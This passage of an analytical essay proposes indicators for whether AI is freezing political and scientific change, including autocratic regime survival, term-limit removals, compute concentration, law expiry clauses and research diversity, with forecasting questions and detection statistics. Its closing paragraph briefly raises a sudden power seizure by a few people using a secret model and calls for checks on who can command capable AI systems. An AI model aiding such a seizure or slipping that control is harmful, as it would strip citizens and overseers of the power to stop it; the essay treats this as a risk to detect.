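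The videos test whether authors understand their own results, but not whether anyone else does. Publishing more papers can also narrow inquiry by overloading readers. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) found that when a field publishes more papers each year, citations concentrate on already famous work and new ideas have more trouble getting noticed. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) proposes giving mathematicians academic credit for "motivated explanations" similar to the credit they have had for proofs. This would reward the work that AI's speed has made scarce, although AI may also learn to write good explanations.

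### Fast answers and fewer questions

Rapid progress within fields can coexist with a shortage of new questions, at least for a while. Imagine a field with 1,000 open questions that answers 50 a year, where each answer raises one new question. It can go on like this forever. AI then lets it answer 200 a year, and its future depends on how many new questions each answer raises:

| New questions per answer | Open questions after 5 years | Open questions after 10 years |
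|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 0 |

In the last case, the field answers 2,000 questions in ten years and then has none left. Judged only by the number of results, that decade would be the best in the field's history.

Nobody has measured this ratio. It was probably well above 1 for the refutation of ETH, which reopened many problems at once, and must be close to zero for the thousandth variation on a known theorem. The average therefore depends on what people use AI for and whether they understand the answers well enough to see what to ask next.

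STOC's new rules require authors to disclose any substantial use of AI, and its public list includes papers that the committee will reject. As an easy first step, researchers could compare the topics of papers with substantial AI use with those of the rest, without guessing AI use from abstracts as Hao and colleagues did. But authors choose whether to use AI, so the comparison could not show that AI caused any difference.

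An experiment could test whether AI narrows or widens inquiry. Funders might take 200 subfields and give a random half of them generous access to the best models several years early. They would have to randomize whole subfields, because scientists who don't use AI may still follow their colleagues into popular topics. After five and ten years, experts who didn't know which subfields had received early access would count the papers, topics and new questions in each. They would also ask researchers to explain important results from their own subfield and adapt them to a new problem without AI. If researchers in the subfields with early access published more but covered fewer topics and asked fewer new questions than the others, AI would be narrowing inquiry. If new questions grew as fast as answers, the contraction that Hao and colleagues measured would be a poor guide to where science is heading.

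## Signs that forecasters could track

Forecasters usually predict events, such as elections, wars and product launches. Stagnation would be an absence of events, but a good, stable democracy can also go decades without much happening. In Switzerland, the same four parties have held nearly every seat in the national government since 1959. Forecasters could not easily tell Switzerland from North Korea if they tracked only how often the ruling parties change.

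What happens when somebody tries to change a society's institutions is a more useful sign than how often those institutions change. Swiss citizens who collect 100,000 signatures can force a national vote on changing the constitution. In March 2024, voters used this route to raise state pensions against the advice of the government and parliament. North Koreans have no comparable route. Forecasters could track whether challengers have a legal route, whether anyone has recently used it against the wishes of those in power, and whether those in power accepted the result.

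A few failed challenges don't prove much. If ten independent challengers have all failed, the chance of success could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. After 30 failures, it could still be as high as 9.5%. The test is hardest to apply where nobody mounts a challenge, because people may be satisfied, afraid or, in MacAskill's scenario, designed to be content. Forecasters can then look at smaller disputes, for example by checking whether courts still rule against ministers.

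### Existing work on measuring lock-in

Formation Research has tried to define lock-in so that researchers can measure it. It counts a feature of the world as locked in if the feature stays constant, within chosen error bounds, from one time to a much later one. The bounds allow for small changes, since the Great Wall of China is still the same wall even if some bricks have moved. Formation Research is mainly concerned with values, decision-making structures, cultural norms and scientific progress, and with cases that are harmful, oppressive, persistent or widespread.

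Whether something counts as a lock-in can depend on which feature and bounds are chosen. For example, the Communist Party has governed China since 1949, but its economic policy changed greatly after 1978. The definition also identifies a lock-in only after it has lasted a long time, which is too late for a warning, and it doesn't account for whether anyone could have changed the feature.

Formation Research has also proposed testing AI models by prompting them and scoring their answers for behaviour that could contribute to lock-in. It hopes the British government will use these tests on new models. The tests might identify a dangerous model before its release, but they couldn't show whether a society was losing its ability to change.

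Existing forecasts of lasting tyranny look too far ahead to check. Caplan gave a 5% chance to a thousand-year regime, which nobody could confirm before about the year 3000. Forecasters need questions about intermediate steps that they can settle within a few years.

### Rulers, term limits and reversals

Removing a term limit is a useful sign because it is public and has a date. Freedom House (2026) names six countries where presidents cleared the way in 2025 to stay in office longer: Cameroon, Chad, Côte d'Ivoire, Djibouti, El Salvador and Guinea-Bissau. *Render unto Caesar just a little bit longer* finds that removing constitutional term limits cuts a leader's risk of losing office by more than 40%. For a leader with an 8% risk each year, a 40% cut would raise the chance of lasting another 20 years from 19% to 37%. Some of the measured reduction in risk may come from selection, since a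 leader who can rewrite the constitution is probably already secure.

Long tenure among political leaders is a later sign. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, five sitting African heads of state had been in power for more than 30 years as of 2025. One, Paul Biya of Cameroon, was seeking an eighth term at 92.

Autocratic regimes often outlast their leaders. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) covers 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010, and defines a regime by the rules that determine which group leaders come from and who influences policy. When assassins killed Egypt's president Anwar Sadat, Hosni Mubarak took over from within the same group, so the regime continued. Only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies ended the regime, and more than half of the regimes that ended gave way to another autocracy. Replacing one autocracy with another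 shows that rulers can still lose power, but not that ordinary people can choose who replaces them.

V-Dem, a project based at the University of Gothenburg, tracks these wider changes by asking thousands of experts to score countries. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, though borderline cases mean the number of autocracies could be between 84 and 105. The report also finds 44 countries becoming more autocratic and 18 becoming more democratic, compared with 12 and 27 in 2005.

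This is bad news for democracy, but it is not yet evidence of a freeze. Ten of the 18 democratizing countries are making what V-Dem calls a U-turn, a recovery from an earlier decline. Autocracies that start to democratize succeed about 70% of the time. A freeze would become more plausible if U-turns became rare or if most attempts at democratization failed. According to Re: Russia, V-Dem's founding director, Staffan Lindberg, also observes that the current wave of autocratization is slower than those of the twentieth century and usually leads to less consolidation and violence.

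Measures of election quality would give poor warning on their own. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar of Forethought describes a future in which Americans still vote and get richer while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. Election quality scores might not change in that future. V-Dem's separate measure of how well the legislature restrains the executive could give better warning. In the United States, it fell by a third in 2025, while election scores stayed stable.

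### Police, soldiers and computing power

Forecasters tracking the automation of security forces would ideally know how many people have to obey before a government can use force against its citizens, but governments don't publish that number. The closest available data are in Feldstein's *Digital Repression Index (updated 2024 data)* (2025), which covers governments' use of digital repression and their capacity for it from 2005 to 2024.

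Digital repression is a poor indicator of how far a state has automated force. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) measures digital repression with an index of six practices, including social media monitoring, internet filtering and shutdowns. When dictatorships increased these practices, they also used more torture and political killings. Digital tools therefore seem to have helped human enforcers do more rather than replacing them.

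The same research gives little sign that digital repression was making regimes permanent. A one-unit rise in the index, slightly more than a standard deviation, lowered the chance of a protest in a given year by 4–6 percentage points, from a baseline of 58%. Regimes with more digital repression were less likely to fall than others, but when a regime increased its own use, its risk of falling hardly changed. The data end in 2017, so they don't cover the latest AI. A clearer warning would be a government that halved its police force but could still make as many arrests, which forecasters could detect from staffing figures and procurement contracts.

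Computing power is easier to count. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that, as of March 2025, the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in their database and China about 15%. Companies' share of the total had risen from about 40% in 2019 to 80%. The database covers only part of the world's capacity.

A standard measure of concentration converts such shares into an equivalent number of equal-sized owners:

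Effective number = 1 / Σ sᵢ²

Here sᵢ is each owner's share. If many small countries divide the remaining 10%, the effective number of countries is about 1.7. For comparison, 80,000 Hours notes that no company earns as much as 1% of the world's GDP. AI computing is therefore far more concentrated than the overall economy, at least by country.

A computer's location doesn't show who controls it. Rival companies own most American computing capacity, though one government could pressure all of them. Many also rely on the same suppliers, including the chip designer Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Forecasters should therefore calculate separate figures for countries, owners and suppliers.

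Forecasters should also count the developers close to the frontier. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026, so neither was the only developer able to do it. Rivals in different countries provide more protection than rivals in the same country, because a single government could merge or take over companies within its borders.

### Rules, writing and research

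Before a legislature votes on an AI law, anyone can check whether it has an expiry date. The EU's AI Act requires periodic reviews but doesn't expire. Neither of the two 2026 proposals, one from Sanders and Casar and the other from Altman and Brockman, has a fixed end date.

An expiry date helps only if legislators use it to reconsider the law. In 2008, Congress created the surveillance powers known as Section 702 and set them to expire, then renewed them in 2012, 2018 and 2024. Opponents could demand changes each time, but the main powers survived. The ease of amending a law matters too. A permanent law that an ordinary majority can repeal is less worrying than a ten-year agreement that can be changed only with every member's consent.

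To track beliefs, forecasters could repeat Qiu and colleagues' measure of the variety of ideas in ChatGPT conversations each time a company updates its model. They would also need writing that people produced without AI. Handwritten exam essays would be a good source, because examiners set similar tasks every year and some exam boards may have kept essays from before ChatGPT. If variety fell in both the conversations and the essays, changes in how people use chatbots would be a much weaker explanation than if it fell in the conversations alone.

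To track stagnation in research, forecasters could apply Hao and colleagues' method to whole fields over time, instead of comparing papers that used AI with those that didn't.

The levels of concern in the table are rough judgements, and reaching any one of them would not be enough to show a freeze. The table leaves out workers' share of income because that share doesn't show whether workers have lost political influence.

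| Indicator | Data source | Latest baseline | Level that would cause concern | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of term limits | Freedom House | Six countries in 2025 | More than ten a year for three years | A leader can obey the limit and rule through a stand-in |
| Leaders in power for over 30 years | Council on Foreign Relations | Five in Africa in 2025 | Ten in Africa | A regime can outlast its leader |
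| U-turns towards democracy | Nord and colleagues | Ten countries in 2025 | Fewer than three for five years | U-turns also become rare if few democracies decline |
| Automation of security forces | Staffing and procurement records; Feldstein's index as a substitute | No direct count | Half the staff with no loss of enforcement | Digital repression can rise without replacing anyone |
| Share of AI computing power | Pilz and colleagues | United States 75%, China 15% in March 2025 | One company with more than half | Location and ownership don't always show control |
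| Developers near the frontier | Published benchmark results | At least two in October 2026 | One developer a year ahead of all others | Companies may hide their best models |
| Expiry and amendment clauses | Texts of laws and agreements | No automatic expiry in the EU's AI Act or the two proposals | Binding rules with no expiry that an ordinary majority can't change | Legislators can renew a law by routine |
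| Variety of human writing | Chat records and handwritten essays | Variety in ChatGPT conversations turned down at all three updates with enough data | Falls in both sources after several updates | Essay topics and marking schemes change |
| Range of research topics | Hao and colleagues' method | AI papers cover a 4.63% narrower range | Whole fields narrow for five years while output grows | Shared technical vocabulary makes papers look alike |

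### Whether forecasters would notice fewer regime exits

If AI made autocracies more durable, forecasters would see fewer of them end. Suppose the world has 60 autocracies, each with a 5% chance of ending in any year, and new ones replace those that fall. Over five years, forecasters would expect 60 × 0.05 × 5 = 15 to end. If AI halved that chance, they would expect 7.5.

Chance alone makes the total vary. If exits are independent, there would be eight or fewer about 4% of the time at the old rate and 66% of the time at half that rate. Eight or fewer exits would therefore be fairly good evidence that the rate had fallen. But if AI had halved the rate, this test would still miss the change about a third of the time.

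Real data make the test slightly weaker. Frantz and colleagues count 41 regime collapses from 2001 to 2017, a rate of 3.8% a year, or about 12 every five years.

| Scenario | Exits expected without AI's effect | Exits expected with it | Warning level | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detecting the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented figures, five years, rate halved | 15 | 7.5 | 8 or fewer | 4% | 66% |
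| Real rate, five years, rate halved | 12 | 6 | 6 or fewer | 5% | 61% |
| Real rate, five years, rate cut by a quarter | 12 | 9 | 6 or fewer | 5% | 21% |
| Real rate, ten years, rate halved | 24 | 12 | 15 or fewer | 3% | 84% |

Waiting ten years makes the test much better, but it also gives a durable regime ten more years to entrench itself. A smaller effect would probably go unnoticed for a long time.

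Regimes also tend to fall in waves, as they have since the French Revolution, which makes these percentages too optimistic. According to Geddes and colleagues, only five of the 16 countries that were communist in 1988 kept their regime through the crisis that followed. In *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018) find that about 20% of the world's regimes broke down in 1848, compared with 1–5% a year between 1880 and the First World War.

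Suppose every shock brings down two or three regimes at once. The expected number of exits is still 12 without AI's effect and six with it, and six or fewer exits still trigger a warning. The last column shows how confident forecasters should be after a warning that AI has halved the rate, if they initially gave that a 20% chance and otherwise expected no change.

| How regimes fall | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detecting the effect | Confidence after a warning |
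|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 5% | 61% | 77% |
| In pairs | 15% | 65% | 52% |
| In threes | 24% | 68% | 42% |

Five quiet years are much less informative if they could just be a gap between waves. Conversely, one large wave could hide that AI had made most regimes safer.

Causes other than AI could also make dictatorships fall less often. From 1946 to 2000, 198 fell, or 3.6 a year. From 2001 to 2017, before ChatGPT existed, the rate was a third lower, at 2.4 a year. The threats to dictators also changed. Coups ended about a third of the regimes that fell in the earlier period but only 9% in the later one, while the share ended by protests rose from 16% to 23%.

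The average failure rate of autocracies can fall when the mix of regime types changes, even if no regime becomes more secure. Geddes and colleagues put the yearly risk of failure at about 13% for military regimes and 2% for monarchies. Suppose that 20 of 60 autocracies are military regimes with a 13% risk, and that the other 40 have a 3% risk. On average, 3.8 would fail each year. If only five were military regimes and the other 55 had a 3% risk, the average would be 2.3, a fall of about 40% that AI did not cause.

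The total also depends on how a regime is defined, so forecasters have to choose a definition before they start counting. For the same countries and years, Djuve and colleagues count 925 regimes, while Geddes and colleagues count 280 autocratic regimes and 207 democratic periods. Geddes and colleagues treat Iran under the Pahlavi shahs as a single regime, for example, but Djuve and colleagues divide it at the invasion of 1941 and the coup of 1953.

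A better test would compare autocracies that have adopted a lot of AI with otherwise similar ones that have not. Global recessions and waves of revolution would affect both groups, so a difference between them would be easier to attribute to AI. The comparison would still not be conclusive, because richer and more capable governments probably adopt AI sooner.

### Five questions for forecasters

These questions cover separate mechanisms and don't require anyone to judge whether a freeze has begun.

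1. Will six or fewer autocratic regimes end between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2031? Three political scientists would apply Geddes and colleagues' rules to countries with more than a million people, leave out regimes removed by foreign invasion, and decide by majority.
2. Will at least five of the 44 countries that V-Dem listed as autocratizing in 2025 be on its list of democratizing countries for 2030? V-Dem's report published in 2031 would settle the question. The original list of 44 would stand even if V-Dem later revised its scores. The question would be void if V-Dem published no such list by the end of 2031.
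3. Will one company control more than half of the world's AI computing capacity on 31 December 2028? Forecasters would use the latest estimate that Epoch AI publishes before 1 July 2029. Capacity would count if the company owned it or rented it for exclusive use. The question would be void if Epoch AI published no suitable estimate.
4. If the US Congress enacts a ban or pause on developing some kind of AI before 1 January 2029, will the restriction expire automatically within ten years? The text of the first such law would settle the question, which would be void if Congress passed none.
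5. Before 1 January 2031, will a government use armed machines against a protest in its own country without a person approving each use of force? Tear gas and rubber bullets would count, but weapons that a person fires remotely would not. The answer would be yes if a United Nations body, or at least two of Reuters, the Associated Press and Agence France-Presse, reported it as established fact.

A yes to the first, third or fifth question would raise concern, while a yes to the second or fourth would lower it. At the 2001–2017 rate, the chance of a yes to the first question is about 5% if exits are independent, but about 24% if regimes fall in threes. The second question has the advantage of not requiring a complete change of regime. Our World in Data's *Democratic change* (2026) notes that only about 32% of V-Dem's 680 episodes of regime transformation between 1900 and 2019 produced one.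 V-Dem's next data should be available on Our World in Data in March 2027, so forecasters could check their early predictions within months.

### Early warnings and reassuring signs

The most useful warnings come while people can still act on them. If an AI bill has no expiry date, legislators can add one before they pass it. Large data centres take long enough to build that regulators could notice one company pulling ahead, and courts or voters can sometimes stop a president from removing a term limit. Contracts for armed robots may appear before the robots do, unless the government keeps the contracts secret.

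If fewer regimes fell, forecasters would probably notice too late to help the countries concerned. Unusually long rule by individual leaders is also a late sign, because it takes decades to observe. Forecasters could detect changes in the variety of writing and research sooner, but only if AI companies share their data and researchers measure that variety before most people have adopted the new models.

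The most reassuring event would be a government with extensive AI surveillance losing an election and handing over power, since that would show that voters could still remove rulers who had such tools. Concern should also fall if autocracies that use AI heavily keep ending as often as autocracies did before, if several developers in different countries stay close to the frontier of AI, or if legislators let an AI restriction lapse once its original purpose is gone. A steady supply of new research topics in the fields that use AI most would also be a good sign.

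These indicators would give little warning of a sudden takeover. If a few people used a secret model to seize power, annual measures might look normal until it happened. Detecting that danger would require inspections inside AI companies and armed forces, including checks on who can give orders to their most capable systems and whether anyone else can stop them.
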